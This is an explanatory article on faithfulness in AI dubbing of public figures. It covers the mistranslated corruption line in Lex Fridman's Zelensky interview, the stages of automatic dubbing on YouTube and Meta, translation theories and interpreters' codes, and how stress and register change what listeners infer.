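# Faithfulness in AI translation and dubbing of public figures

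## How AI dubbing of a public figure works

AI dubbing uses software to translate recorded speech and speak the translation in place of the original voice. Video platforms apply it to ordinary uploads, and publishers apply it to interviews with heads of government. Many systems use a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice, which produces a voice-cloned dub. A listener who does not know the source language, the one the person spoke, hears a familiar voice say sentences in the target language that the person never said. The listener has to trust that those sentences match the original in meaning and manner.

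The American podcaster Lex Fridman used AI dubbing for his interview with Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine. They met in Kyiv, and Fridman published almost three hours of conversation on 5 January 2025. Fridman wanted to speak Russian, the only language in which both are fluent, because he feared that an interpreter would fail to convey the president's wit and humanity. Zelensky, whose country was under Russian missile attack, refused to give the whole interview in Russian and said that what they discussed mattered more than how they discussed it. They switched between Ukrainian, Russian and English. Viewers could choose an audio track entirely in one of the three languages, or the original mixture with subtitles. The English dub was the default, and the original was listed in the menu as "English (UK)". ElevenLabs, a New York company that makes synthetic voices, helped produce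 the dubs.

Late in the interview Fridman asked about corruption. Zelensky's synthetic English voice answered that where Ukraine saw risks with donated weapons, "we slapped everyone on the wrist". What Zelensky had said, according to a correction notice on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Captions & Transcripts* page, was "Ми били по руках всіх", literally "we hit everyone on the hands". The two phrases share a picture and mean nearly opposite things. In English a slap on the wrist is a token punishment, while Zelensky was describing a crackdown. Igor Sushko, a user of the social network X, objected on the day of publication and accused Fridman of twisting the line on purpose. Novyny.LIVE's *Zelenskyy's interview*, a Ukrainian news report on the dispute, reproduces the post. (It also gives the phrase in Russian, an easy slip with a conversation that kept changing language; Fridman's notice has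 it in Ukrainian.)

Fridman apologised, promised a correction and invited the audience to choose among seven replacements. Three kept the image of hands: "we slapped everyone's hands", "we hit everyone's hands" and "we beat everyone's hands". The other four conveyed the meaning without it. In two of them Ukraine "cracked down" on everyone, with or without the word "hard", and the other two were "we firmly reprimanded everyone" and "we punished everyone". Novyny.LIVE reported that Fridman found the last of these the easiest to understand but not quite accurate, since he took the president to mean decisively stopping things before any crime had taken place. His two favourites were "we hit everyone's hands" and "we cracked down hard on everyone".

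The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Volodymyr Zelenskyy* now has "we cracked down hard on everyone" both in the corruption chapter and in the first minute of the episode, where Fridman had used the answer as a preview. The audio took longer to fix than the text. Fridman corrected the captions and posted a separate video with the right English audio while YouTube was still replacing the track on the main video. Anyone who heard the whole answer, rather than a short clip, had reason to doubt the translation about a slap on the wrist, because a few sentences later Zelensky says that Ukrainian soldiers would kill arms sellers with their own hands, without trial.

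Haste is a more likely explanation than malice. In closing remarks recorded for the same episode, before anyone had complained, Fridman said that the translation was a separate job from the speech synthesis, and that AI had done part of it and humans "a lot". The team had hours to translate among three languages, in all six directions. He already regretted spending too little time finding good translators, especially into English. Neither he nor the press account attributes the wrist line to a particular person or program, so the episode is poor evidence about machine translation itself and better evidence about a setup in which a cloned voice speaks whatever text it receives.

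### From the recording to the dub

According to Rijo's *Explaining auto dubbing* (2026), commercial systems still follow a sequence of steps that Amazon researchers set out in January 2020. Each step receives only the previous step's output, unless the designers also give it other information from the original.

First, speech recognition software identifies the language and produces a transcript, normally with timings. The transcript omits everything audible besides the words, such as pitch, loudness, pauses, a laugh or a catch in the voice, so an ironic "wonderful" looks the same as a sincere one. Recognition errors also carry over into the translation, because the translation step has no recording to check the transcript against. Google's help page for YouTube publishers, *Use automatic dubbing*, lists accents, dialects and background noise as causes of error, and warns that a wrong language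 setting can produce a mistranslated dub. That setting is designed for one main language per video, but Fridman and Zelensky sometimes changed language from one word to the next.

The translation step takes the transcript, usually a sentence at a time, and passes on only text in the target language, so the source wording is lost. Listeners to the synthetic Zelensky could not have told from the English sentence that the Ukrainian verb was "hit". Google acknowledges that its system may have trouble with idioms, proper nouns and jargon, all of which are common in political speech.

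The translated sentence also has to fit the time the original took, because the video keeps its original timing. The Amazon team built a translation model that aims for a preferred length and aligned its output with the rhythm of the source speech. The synthesizer then speeds up or slows down each utterance to fit its slot. When the slot is short, a translator will tend to drop words the sentence can do without, often hedges or polite forms of address. YouTube does not dub videos in which people speak so fast that the dub would be unlistenable. Timing does not justify choosing "We slapped everyone on the wrist" over "we cracked down hard on everyone", however. Both have eight syllables, if "everyone" counts as three, and the Ukrainian has seven.

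Speech synthesis turns the timed text into sound. It can reproduce both the speaker's timbre and the tone of a particular sentence, such as anger or amusement. Advertising tends to blur the two. Instagram's *Expanding Translations to More Languages to Help You Reach Bigger Audiences*, a notice to people who post videos, promises "the sound and tone of your voice". A voice clone copies timbre from recordings of the person, but the text doesn't contain the tone, so the system must either guess it or take it from the source audio. ElevenLabs' co-founder Mati Staniszewski, quoted in Mezha.Media's *ElevenLabs AI service translated Zelensky's interview with Lex Fridman*, describes a model that adjusts its delivery to the wider context of the words. A system that guesses tone this way may well give a wrong translation a delivery that matches the mistranslated words. YouTube's Expressive Speech instead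 carries pitch, intonation and energy over from the source, though Rijo notes that as recently as April 2025, YouTube's guidance said that tone and emotion did not transfer.

Reviewers disagreed about how well the Zelensky dub preserved his tone and emphasis. Mezha.Media wrote that his intonation and emotion came through in every language, while Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky takes on Putin apologists, US skeptics on 3-hour Lex Fridman podcast* called the voices awkward. These are impressions, and finding out how much tone and emphasis a dub loses would require measuring it.

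Mixing then replaces the original voice with the new one and keeps the music, applause and room noise, which software has separated from the original track. A crowd's laughter can survive as background, but the speaker's own chuckle may be lost because it is neither a word nor background sound.

If the publisher chooses lip sync, the software alters the picture so that the mouth seems to form the new words. Buddhika Kottahachchi, YouTube's product lead for dubbing, has spoken of "intricate pixel-level changes". Dubbing writers have long sought a similar effect by choosing words to match the visible mouth movements, which somewhat compromises the wording. Lip sync removes the last visible sign that the person was speaking another language. Instagram promotes this effect, saying "it looks like you're actually speaking the language".

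Some models translate speech directly into speech without producing text first, so a rise in pitch or a long pause in the source can in principle shape the result. The chain discards those features when it transcribes the speech and has to recover them later, but the transcript makes its output easier to check. Publishers on YouTube can read the text of a dub before they release it. The dubbing company Deepdub, which uses the same sequence of translation, voice generation and mixing, has a person verify the translation and the emotion of the voice, according to NVIDIA's *Deepdub's AI Redefines Dubbing From Hollywood to Bollywood*. With a direct model, the reviewer must first transcribe the output, and even then may not be able to tell a mishearing from a mistranslation. The two designs can overlap. Expressive Speech is in effect a chain that also carries pitch and energy separately from the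 text.

### Subtitles, voice-over, dubs and interpreting

Journalists often call any spoken translation a voice-over. Corbett (2026), in *Here's Why You Might Be Hearing AI Voice-Overs On YouTube*, uses the word for YouTube's automatic dubs, and the Kyiv Independent used it for the Zelensky tracks. The distinctions between kinds of spoken translation matter here because each kind leaves the audience a different amount of the original to judge the translation by.

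| Kind | Who or what conveys the translation | What the audience still hears of the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | Written text | Everything |
| Voice-over | A second voice on top of the first | The original, faintly, underneath |
| Ordinary dub | An actor or a stock synthetic voice | Nothing |
| Voice-cloned dub | A synthetic copy of the speaker's voice | Nothing, though it may seem otherwise |
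| Live interpreting | An interpreter or a machine, a few seconds behind | Often the original as well, in the room or under the broadcast |

*Where You Build Is Who You Are*, an article by the venture capital firm a16z, describes an extreme form of voice-over in Poland, in which one actor reads every part in a foreign film, male and female, in a monotone. The article traces the founding of ElevenLabs, in which a16z has invested, partly to frustration with these films. This kind of voice-over conveys almost none of the original performance, but nobody mistakes the reader for the film star. A cloned voice may convey much more of the performance, but viewers can mistake it for the star's own voice.

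Live interpreting leaves no time to revise the translation. When Fridman spoke with Zelensky in Kyiv, he heard the interpreter two or three seconds late, under a loud hiss in his earpiece. He found the translation incomplete and had to piece together Zelensky's meaning as they talked. Machines now translate live speech too. Meta sells glasses that translate conversations as they happen, and Qureshi (2026) reports in *Made On YouTube 2026 Event Unveils Major AI Upgrades* that YouTube announced real-time dubbing of live streams in September 2026. Live dubbing replaces the speaker's voice with a translation that nobody has had time to check.

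### Who takes part

The Zelensky dub involved a speaker, a publisher, a toolmaker, a platform and an audience. Zelensky, the speaker, heard on air, almost two hours in, that the conversation would come out in several languages in his own voice, though he may already have known. Fridman, the publisher, arranged the translation, chose which track viewers would hear first, and made the correction. ElevenLabs, the toolmaker, supplied the voices. YouTube, the platform, carried the tracks and controlled how quickly the corrected one replaced the faulty one. Audience members who knew both languages found the mistake.

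When Lex Fridman interviewed Indian prime minister Narendra Modi, ElevenLabs put Modi's voice into English and Fridman's into Hindi, and worked closely with both sides on tone and accuracy, according to CIO&Leader's *ElevenLabs Enables multilingual AI Dubbing for Lex Fridman's Podcast*. ElevenLabs also sells dubbing with human-edited translation, with delivery times starting at 24 hours.

With automatic dubbing, the platform also makes the dubbing tool, and the publisher may do nothing. The speaker can have no role either. If a news channel uploads a minister's speech, the channel, not the minister, controls the dubbing settings, whatever the rules on labels and consent may require.

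### Automatic dubbing on YouTube and Meta

YouTube launched automatic dubbing in December 2024 for translation between English and eight other languages. In February 2026 it opened the feature to everyone, raised the number of languages to 27 and brought Expressive Speech to all channels in eight of them, according to its announcement, *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing*. Lip sync was still a pilot. By May millions of channels were using the feature, and YouTube (2026) reported that more than 6 million people a day watched at least ten minutes of dubbed video in December 2025. That figure covers videos of every kind, so it doesn't show how many people heard a dubbed politician.

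According to Google, YouTube can dub English into 20 languages, but most other supported languages only into English. It can therefore dub an American president's speech into Ukrainian, Tamil and Korean, but a Ukrainian president's speech only into English. The Fridman interview would not qualify because it exceeds the 120-minute limit.

Dubbing is on by default for eligible channels. A publisher can switch it off, or review each dub before publishing or deleting it, but cannot edit it. If an automatic dub had produced the phrase "slap on the wrist", the publisher could have removed the whole English track, or replaced it with a separate recording if the channel had access to the feature described in Google's *Add Multi-language features to your videos*. The publisher could not have changed just that phrase, though YouTube says it is building tools for such adjustments. YouTube picks a viewer's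 audio track from their watch history unless they have stated a preference, and Corbett warns that people may be hearing an AI voice without realising it.

Meta's system dubs reels, the short videos on Facebook and Instagram, for publishers who opt in. It clones the speaker's voice, offers optional lip sync, and lets the publisher review or remove a translation. According to Rijo, it launched in August 2025 in English and Spanish. Meta (2025) announced Hindi and Portuguese that October and has since updated the announcement to add five more Indian languages and, in July 2026, French, German, Italian, Japanese and Korean on Instagram, for a total of fourteen. Rijo reports that the system handles at most two speakers, and only if they do not talk over each other, so it can dub a calm interview but not a moderated debate.

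## What translators mean by faithfulness

Fridman's favourite replacements for the wrist line were "we hit everyone's hands", which kept Zelensky's image, and "we cracked down hard on everyone", which kept only his meaning. He had no rule for choosing between them, and translators have never agreed on one. According to *Translation Ethics* (Chesterman, 2018), early Bible translators worked literally for fear of altering the word of God, whereas French Renaissance translators wrote elegant versions, known as *belles infidèles* ("unfaithful beauties"), that were seldom close to the originals. In India, translators handled classical Sanskrit texts much more freely.

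An invented sentence makes the modern theories easier to compare. Suppose a German minister says of a rival in parliament, "Der Herr Kollege hat wohl nicht mehr alle Tassen im Schrank." Word for word, this means "The gentleman colleague presumably no longer has all the cups in the cupboard." The idiom describes someone who is acting as if mad. It is rude but not savage, roughly like "he's lost his marbles". Much of the mockery comes from combining a formal courtesy title with a colloquial idiom. The particle *wohl* ("presumably") presents the insult as a guess, which makes it drier. A translator has to decide how to handle the idiom, the title and *wohl*, and whether a foreign audience should hear the insult at full strength.

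### Matching the wording or the effect

In *Principles of Correspondence* (1964), Eugene Nida, an American linguist who worked on Bible translation, gave the two basic choices their best-known names. He called one of them formal equivalence. The translator matches the source piece by piece, translating nouns as nouns and sentences as sentences, and using the same word each time a term recurs. Idioms stay more or less literal so that readers can see how the original drew on its own culture. The minister's line becomes "My honourable colleague presumably no longer has all the cups in the cupboard."

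Anyone who needs to know exactly how the minister talks has reason to prefer this version. Nida's example is the reader of Plato who wants each key term translated consistently, and a voter tracking a slogan through a politician's speeches has the same interest. But Nida acknowledged that the average reader cannot follow much of such a translation without notes in the margin. A dub cannot include notes, so an English listener who hears about the cups may conclude that the minister has lost his mind.

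With dynamic equivalence, the translator tries to give the new audience substantially the same relationship to the message as the original audience had. Nida defined the result as "the closest natural equivalent to the source-language message". "Equivalent" means that the translation must correspond to the source, "natural" that it must suit the target language, and "closest" that it must come as near to the source as those two requirements allow. "My honourable colleague seems to have lost his marbles" meets this standard fairly well. "Seems" conveys *wohl*, and "lost" preserves the "no longer". Although Nida favoured natural English, he also wanted sarcasm and irony to come through accurately, and every speaker to keep an individual personality, down to social class and dialect. "My colleague is not well" would fail because it turns a jeer into concern.

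"We slapped everyone on the wrist" matches neither the phrase Zelensky used nor the effect he wanted. Nida warned that resemblances between languages mislead translators, who may think French *demander* ("to ask") means "demand". Idioms can mislead them in the same way.

When a translator aims at the effect, the audience learns less about the source. Nida's model example is J. B. Phillips's English New Testament, in which St Paul's instruction to greet one another with a holy kiss becomes a call for "a hearty handshake all around". The greeting is familiar to English readers, but it may mislead them about how early Christians greeted each other. That could be acceptable in a text that people read for guidance. But a politician's words are also evidence about the politician, and a listener who wants to judge him needs to know which gestures and images were his.

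In *Translation Quality Assessment* (2001), Juliane House, a linguist at Hamburg, raised the more basic difficulty that "equivalent response" is useless as a criterion if nobody can measure it. She added that even the most imaginative tests had failed to capture the quality of a translation. In the minister's case there isn't even a single response to match, because his own party laughs while the rival's party shouts.

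The word "equivalence" also covers several qualities, and a translation can have one without the others. Venuti's *1960s–1970s*, an introduction to the theory of those decades, summarises the German scholar Werner Koller's list of them: sameness of content, similarity of register and style, conformity to the conventions of the text type, and comprehensibility to the new audience. "The honourable gentleman has lost his marbles" would follow British parliamentary convention more closely than "my honourable colleague" does, but it would also make the minister sound like a British MP. A claim that a dub is equivalent to the original therefore means little unless the publisher says in which respect.

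### Norms that describe and norms that prescribe

The Israeli scholar Gideon Toury was more interested in how people translate than in how they should. In *The Nature and Role of Norms in Translation*, Toury (1995) borrowed from sociology the idea that norms are a community's shared values turned into instructions for particular situations. Norms fall between strict rules and personal quirks. People learn them as they become part of a community and are normally penalized in some way for breaking them. Researchers can find them by looking for regularities in translations.

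A translator's most general choice is whether to follow the norms of the source or those of the target culture. Toury called the first policy's result adequacy and the second's acceptability. (Vermeer and his followers use "adequacy" differently, to mean fitness for a purpose.) A translation that keeps the cups is adequate in Toury's sense. What counts as acceptable depends on the country, and where people expect ministers to be decorous, a translator might choose "My esteemed colleague is perhaps mistaken". Real translations mix the two policies, and Toury noted that even those that follow the source most closely depart from it somewhere.

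On this view, equivalence is whatever relation between translations and their sources the norms of a time and place produce. Toury's approach is therefore useful for finding out what dubbing systems do. A model trained on translations that soften insults will tend to soften the minister's insults too, and comparing many outputs with their sources could reveal this tendency, but not whether it is wrong. House complained that the descriptive school offers no criteria for judging the merits and weaknesses of a given translation, which is true, although Toury had not set out to supply any. A publisher who defends a softened dub by saying that translators generally do the same has described common practice without showing that it is right for a minister's speech.

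In the 1990s, Andrew Chesterman, of the University of Helsinki, tried to move from describing how translators work to saying how they should work. He proposed that competent professionals keep a relation of relevant similarity between translation and source, make communication work as well as possible for those involved, and answer for their work to the people it affects. He defended these norms by appealing to values such as truth and trust, which give even a translator who would rather ignore the norms some reason to follow them. But people can still disagree about which similarities are relevant. The mockery in the minister's line surely is, and the reference to crockery probably isn't, though a scholar of German political rhetoric would disagree.

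### Purpose and loyalty

Another way to decide what is relevant is to ask what the translation is for. In *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action*, first published in German in 1984, Reiß and Vermeer (2014) put purpose, which they called by the Greek word *skopos*, above everything else. Their highest rule, Trl = f(sk), means that a translation is a function of its purpose, so a text has no single correct translation. Their example is the first chapter of Genesis. Someone translating it as a magical text should reproduce the sound of the words as closely as possible, even if the meaning suffers. Someone translating it as a work of art should satisfy the aesthetic standards of the target culture, and someone translating it as information should convey the meaning.

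The theory is hard to fault when it is applied modestly. An embassy clerk preparing the morning summary writes "The minister questioned his colleague's sanity", while a teacher of German keeps the cups from the original idiom. Neither translation is unfaithful, and swapping them would help nobody.

If the rival's party commissioned a dub so that it could accuse the minister of mocking the sick, the line "My colleague is mentally ill" would suit that purpose perfectly. Nord (2007) recalls in *Function plus Loyalty* that Reiß and Vermeer wrote that in translation "the end justifies the means", and that the theorist Anthony Pym accused their school of producing "mercenary experts" who would serve any purpose that paid.

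The charge is a little unfair, because Reiß and Vermeer require purposes to be justifiable. They also require a translation to cohere with its source, but they rank this fidelity rule last, below the purpose and below the requirement that the translation make sense on its own. This is partly because audiences do not normally compare a translation with its source. They also count an act of communication as provisionally successful for as long as nobody protests. Together, these points make a poor safeguard for a political dub, because viewers who cannot compare it with the source cannot tell whether there is anything to protest. The wrist line drew a protest because some viewers knew both languages.

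Christiane Nord, a former student of Reiß and Vermeer who translated their book into English, kept the purpose rule and added a limit. In her account, translators owe loyalty to the author, the client and the audience, all of whom expect not to be betrayed. She considers a purpose unacceptable if it can be achieved only by betraying one of them. She distinguishes this loyalty between people from fidelity, which she treats as a likeness between texts. In an earlier article, Nord wrote that translators who depart from the conventions their readers rely on have a duty to tell those readers what they are doing and why.

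Nord tested the principle on a German New Testament that she and her husband, the theologian Klaus Berger, published in 1999. Translations of Mark's gospel traditionally call the Son of Man lord of the Sabbath, but Nord and Berger wrote that he has the right to interpret the Sabbath in favour of human beings. A reviewer objected that translators should be servants of the word and not its masters. Nord answered that the Greek phrase, at the time, meant having the competence and the right to interpret a law. For the translation's departures from custom in general, she pointed to its preface of about twenty pages, which explained the couple's methods.

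Loyalty rules out "mentally ill", because the minister was jeering, not making a medical claim. It also rules out "perhaps mistaken", unless the translator tells the audience that the remark has been softened. The case is harder if the minister regrets the remark and the minister's office asks for a milder English dub, because loyalty to the speaker then conflicts with loyalty to the audience, and Nord does not rank the two. She accepts that the parties may want incompatible things, and asks the translator to anticipate the conflict, find a way round it and, if necessary, justify the decision openly. The translator of a book can do this in a preface. A dub seldom has one, and even if the publisher has written a translation brief, viewers are unlikely to have seen it.

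Chesterman describes a change Stefan Moster made when translating a fantastical Finnish novel by Arto Paasilinna into German. The hero, who is to save pagan Finland from Christianity, is born on 20 April. Moster moved the birth to 19 April because many German readers would recognise the original date as Hitler's birthday. (It was also Paasilinna's own birthday, and quite possibly a private joke.) Moster told the publisher but not the author, who might have refused, and defended the change publicly afterwards. Chesterman thinks the decision deserves respect, since the risk of readers taking the novel for neo-Nazi propaganda mattered more than exactness. The same reasoning would be alarming in political translation. If a minister calls a rally for 20 April, foreigners need the real date, whether or not he chose it innocently.

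### Overt and covert translation

House's theory starts from the audience's position. In an overt translation, people know the words were meant for somebody else, and House compares them to eavesdroppers. A covert translation works in the target culture as though it had originated there. Baumgarten (2026) describes it in *(C)overt translation* as appearing to be an original text.

For an overt translation, House expects strict equivalence of wording, genre and register, which in her usage includes subject matter and medium as well as social distance. She accepts that the function cannot stay the same, because the new audience can only observe what the speech did for the old one. For a covert translation, the function and genre must match the original, but the translator may change the wording and register to adjust for differences in how the two societies communicate. House calls this adjustment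 a cultural filter, and says translators should assume that the cultures are compatible unless research shows otherwise. In her terms, someone who softens the minister's words on a hunch that English speakers are more polite has produced a "version" and not a translation.

Political speech mostly calls for overt translation. House's own example, repeated in the online study notes *j house*, is a wartime speech by Winston Churchill that was tied to its time and place and translated after the event. The German minister was likewise addressing a German parliament, and English listeners want to know what he said there. Overt translation lets them judge his words as outsiders.

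The argument is weaker when a politician addresses foreigners directly. When Zelensky answered Fridman, he was speaking to Americans as well as Ukrainians, and he presumably wanted to sound as persuasive as he would in fluent English. A covert translation would serve him well. But those Americans also had to decide whether to believe him about corruption, so they needed to hear his claims made as strongly as he made them, and no more so. A reasonable compromise is to use natural phrasing in the target language but apply no cultural filter to claims, promises or insults.

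House called covert translation "more deceptive" than overt, but she was thinking mainly of written texts. A cloned voice can make an overt translation deceptive too, however closely the translator has kept to the source. House uses the psychologists' term "frame" for a cue, often an unconscious one, that guides how people interpret a message. In a voice-over, the second voice provides such a cue throughout. Without it, even a scrupulously overt translation sounds like an original. If the dub keeps the German idiom about cups, listeners may attribute the odd phrase to the minister's eccentricity when it is ordinary German. If it has him say "lost his marbles", they may quote those words as his and argue about whether a minister should use them. Experiments are needed to find out how often listeners are misled.

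Lawrence Venuti, an American translator and theorist, objects to concealment in written translation too. He argues that translators who aim to be understood instantly rely on values so familiar to their readers that those values "conceal the very fact of translation". Readers who take a fluent translation for the author's own words have no reason to question the translator's choices. Venuti advocates a "foreignizing" style, which resists the stylistic norms of the target language so that the translator becomes visible. In that style, the minister's remark might become "My honourable colleague seems to be a few cups short in the cupboard."

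Foreignizing suits a novel better than a news interview. It can make any foreigner sound quaint in English, and in a cloned voice the quaintness would seem to be the minister's own. Kaisa Koskinen, whose work Chesterman also reviews, pointed out that translators can make themselves visible outside the wording, in material that accompanies the text or in public statements. Fridman did this by publishing a correction notice with the Ukrainian phrase beside the English one. Such a notice leaves the dub sounding natural, but it reaches only people who look for it.

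### What professional codes require

After setting out his norms, Chesterman wrote an oath for translators, modelled on the Hippocratic oath and called Hieronymic after St Jerome, their patron saint. On faithfulness, translators swear only that they will not represent source texts unfairly. Bennett, in *Ethics in translation practice*, dates a dramatic change in scholars' thinking from the oath's publication in 2001. Scholars have since set aside equivalence, faithfulness and loyalty in favour of accountability and social responsibility. Professional associations have changed less, and Chesterman finds that their codes still rest mainly on the idea that a translation should be the same as its source.

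Conference interpreters are the professionals who most often speak for heads of government, but their code has few rules that bear on political speech. The *Code of Professional Ethics* (2012) of the International Association of Conference Interpreters (AIIC) binds members to "integrity, professionalism and confidentiality", and a disciplinary committee can penalise those who breach it. It covers secrecy, qualifications and working conditions at some length, but no article deals with completeness, register, tone or offensive language. The closest provisions are duties meant to make good work possible. Under a later copy, AIIC's *Code of professional ethics*, members must ask for a briefing session whenever appropriate and may not take on other duties at a conference where they are interpreting.

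AIIC, the international association of conference interpreters, presumably leaves fidelity to its members' professionalism. That gives an interpreter latitude at a summit, where an insult rendered at full strength can end the meeting, but its code doesn't explain how to use that latitude. The culture may be changing. Jones (2024), in *Professional Ethics*, quotes the view that conference interpreting has moved towards ethical concerns that used to be more typical of court and community work.

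Courts are far more explicit. Under the *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*, a template for American courts, interpreters must render everything completely and accurately, without altering, omitting, adding or explaining. The commentary extends the duty to style and register, and to statements that are obscene, rambling or incoherent. It rejects word-for-word interpreting where that would distort the meaning, so the code does not demand formal equivalence. A court interpreter could say "lost his marbles", but would breach the code by saying "perhaps mistaken" or by explaining the cups without the court's permission.

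According to the same commentary, interpreters should convey the speaker's emotional emphasis but not re-enact or mimic the emotion. A voice-cloned dub that reproduces a speaker's anger does what a court interpreter must not do. The setting partly explains the difference. Jurors can see and hear the witness for themselves, so a second performance would at best distract them. People watching a dub hear only the synthetic voice, and if it doesn't convey the minister's mockery, they may miss it altogether. The prohibition therefore can't be applied to dubbing unchanged, but it shows how wary courts are of letting an intermediary perform someone else's feelings.

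Courts also differ from conferences in whom the interpreter serves. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics* makes sworn interpreters officers of the court during an assignment, so they work for neither the witness nor the side that called the witness. South Dakota Unified Judicial System's *Interpreter Code of Ethics* states that the purpose is to put people who face a language barrier in the same position, as far as possible, as similar people who face none. If a Spanish-speaking witness curses, the jury should therefore hear the curse in English, as it would from an English-speaking witness. A complete interpretation also preserves the witness's style, because mock jurors in experiments judged witnesses partly by how the interpreter spoke. If political translators adopted the same aim, the minister's insult would sound as rude to an English audience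 as it did to the German one.

Other codes fall between these two. American healthcare interpreters, according to NCIHC's *Supplements*, may not leave out or distort a message because it offends them or makes them uncomfortable, and they must include what a speaker conveys through formality and style. ITI's *Code of Professional Conduct*, which covers British translators as well as interpreters, forbids them to "materially alter or omit" any of the meaning. The word "materially" allows small losses, which translators of long texts probably need, but it leaves the professional to decide whether dropping *wohl* counts as one. Viezzi's *Rules of Professional Conduct* compares codes for several settings and argues that interpreters do fundamentally the same job in all of them. If so, AIIC and the courts differ mostly in how they word their rules, and AIIC could close the gap without asking its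 members to work differently.

### Where the accounts agree and where they part

Hardly anyone in this debate wants a word-for-word copy. Nida starts from the premise that no translation can be fully exact, Toury found shifts everywhere, and the American court commentary prohibits literal renderings that distort the meaning. None of them would readily defend "My colleague is mentally ill" as a report of what the minister said, either. Reiß and Vermeer could reject its purpose as unjustifiable, and Nord would call it a betrayal. Toury would not judge it himself but would expect the translator's own community to object. They all accept that several renderings between the literal one about cups and the false diagnosis can be right, depending on who is listening and why.

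Translation theorists and courts disagree about what to sacrifice when a translator cannot keep everything. Nida puts meaning before style. Courts refuse to give up register, because a witness's manner of speaking is part of the evidence. House would first ask whether the audience is overhearing words meant for someone else, and Reiß and Vermeer would ask what the client needs. The courts' approach suits public figures best, since voters and foreign governments also treat manner as evidence. It is also the hardest approach for a dubbing system, which has to fit each sentence into a fixed time slot.

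Theorists disagree about whether people should notice that they are hearing a translation. Nida approvingly quotes the Bible translator Edgar Goodspeed, who said the best translation "makes the reader forget that it is a translation at all". Venuti objects to making readers forget this, and Nord would allow it only if nobody is deceived. A publisher who chooses a cloned voice is in effect adopting Goodspeed's view.

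## Register, tone and emphasis, and what listeners take from them

American courts expect an interpreter to preserve a witness's manner as well as the facts. Applying that standard to a politician's dub requires defining manner, much of which consists of register, tone and emphasis. Register is the level of formality, politeness and social distance that word choice conveys. Tone is the attitude a speaker shows towards the subject or the audience, such as anger, irony or warmth. Emphasis marks one part of a sentence as the important or contrasting part.

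A speaker can change register, tone or emphasis without changing the other two, though people confuse them in ordinary talk ("I didn't like his tone" can be a complaint about any of them). A German speaker who switches from "Wissen Sie, was Sie da sagen?" to "Weißt du, was du da sagst?" is still asking "Do you know what you're saying?" but has changed the register, from the formal pronoun *Sie* to the familiar *du*. A committee chair who says "Thank you for that contribution, Minister" gratefully, and an hour later says it again through clenched teeth, has kept the register and changed the tone. In "The minister resigned on Monday", a speaker can change the emphasis without sounding politer or angrier. Stressing "Monday" corrects somebody who thought it was Tuesday, while stressing "minister" corrects somebody who thought it was the ambassador.

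These features affect one another. A German who suddenly calls an old friend *Sie* is using register to convey a cold tone. Distinguishing them is still useful for tracing what a translation loses, because register is mostly in the words, which a transcript preserves, while tone and emphasis are often only in the delivery.

### Emphasis and the alternatives it raises

Suppose reporters ask a government spokesman about talks with a rebel group, and he answers, "We did not promise them money." How they interpret this depends on which word he stresses. The linguist Mats Rooth gave the standard explanation in *A Theory of Focus Interpretation* (1992).

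On Rooth's account a sentence has two meanings. One is the ordinary meaning. The other is a set of alternatives, which results from replacing the stressed part (linguists call it the focus) with other things of the same kind. It is easiest to start without the "not". If the stress falls on "them", the two meanings are:

- ordinary meaning: we promised them money
- alternatives: {we promised *x* money}, where *x* is any person or group

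The alternatives include "we promised the mediators money" and "we promised the hostages' families money". The context must then narrow these to a set that contains the sentence itself and at least one rival. By adding "not", the spokesman denies one member of the set but leaves the others open, and listeners will often suspect that one of them is true.

| What the spokesman says | Alternatives | What a listener may conclude |
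|---|---|---|
| WE did not promise them money | *x* promised them money | Somebody else made the promise |
| We DID NOT promise them money | We promised them money | The accusation is false |
| We did not PROMISE them money | We offered, lent or paid them money | Money came up, but without a commitment |
| We did not promise THEM money | We promised *x* money | Some other group has a promise |
| We did not promise them MONEY | We promised them *x* | The rebels will get something else, perhaps weapons |

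The spokesman has not asserted any of the inferences in the last column. He could add "or anybody else" to the fourth version without contradicting himself, but without that addition, the reporters would be right to ask who did get a promise. A dub that moves the stress from "did not" to "them" therefore turns a flat denial into something close to an admission, even though every word is correct.

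Stressing the wrong word in a sentence with "only" can make a true statement false. Suppose the government promised the rebels money and an amnesty, and promised other groups nothing. "We only promised THEM money" is true because no other group was promised money, but "We only promised them MONEY" is false because the rebels were also promised an amnesty.

A flat reading doesn't avoid the problem. When English speakers intend no contrast, they normally put the main stress on the last content word, which here is "money". They also stress "money" when they want to contrast it with something else, so a listener who already suspects an arms deal may hear a hint of one in a neutral dub.

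### Register and the pronouns English lacks

Modern standard English has one "you", while German has *Sie* and *du*, French has *vous* and *tu*, and Ukrainian has *vy* and *ty*. The choice between them shows how close two people are and sometimes which of them ranks higher. Telling a German police officer "Das geht dich nichts an" instead of "Das geht Sie nichts an" is insolent in a way that "That's none of your business" doesn't show. An English dub could convey the insolence with "None of your business, mate", but "mate" adds a chumminess that the German lacks.

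A translator working from English into Ukrainian has to choose between a formal and an informal "you", a distinction the English speaker never expressed. Anyone translating Fridman's questions to Zelensky had to make this choice, and leaving the pronoun out would not have helped much, since verb endings usually show it too. The formal *vy* is the obvious form for a president, and few viewers would notice it. The informal *ty* would have suggested either friendship or contempt.

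Japanese verbs can express different levels of respect. "Daitōryō ga kuru", "Daitōryō ga kimasu" and "Daitōryō ga irasshaimasu" all mean "The president is coming". The first verb is plain, the second is polite to the listener, and the third is both polite to the listener and deferential to the president. Suppose an American senator who despises the president tells a committee, "The president is coming". *Irasshaimasu* would express a deference she doesn't feel, and *kuru* might make her sound uncouth. *Kimasu* is the safest choice, though it is still more polite to her listeners than the English.

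Every Japanese version has to choose a level of politeness, so adding one isn't unfaithful in itself. A sensible rule is to use the form people in the speaker's position ordinarily use, and to depart from it only when the original gives a reason. A Japanese viewer is unlikely to draw conclusions about the senator from the polite *kimasu*, but a translator who picks the honorific *irasshaimasu* or the plain *kuru* should be able to point to something the senator said or did that justifies it.

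### Tone in irony, hedging and threats

An ironic speaker conveys an attitude that conflicts with the literal words. If a foreign minister says "Our neighbours have been enormously helpful" with a slow, heavy "enormously", a week after the neighbours closed the border, everyone in the room knows it is a complaint. A dub in a warm voice would put on the record a compliment that the neighbours might well quote.

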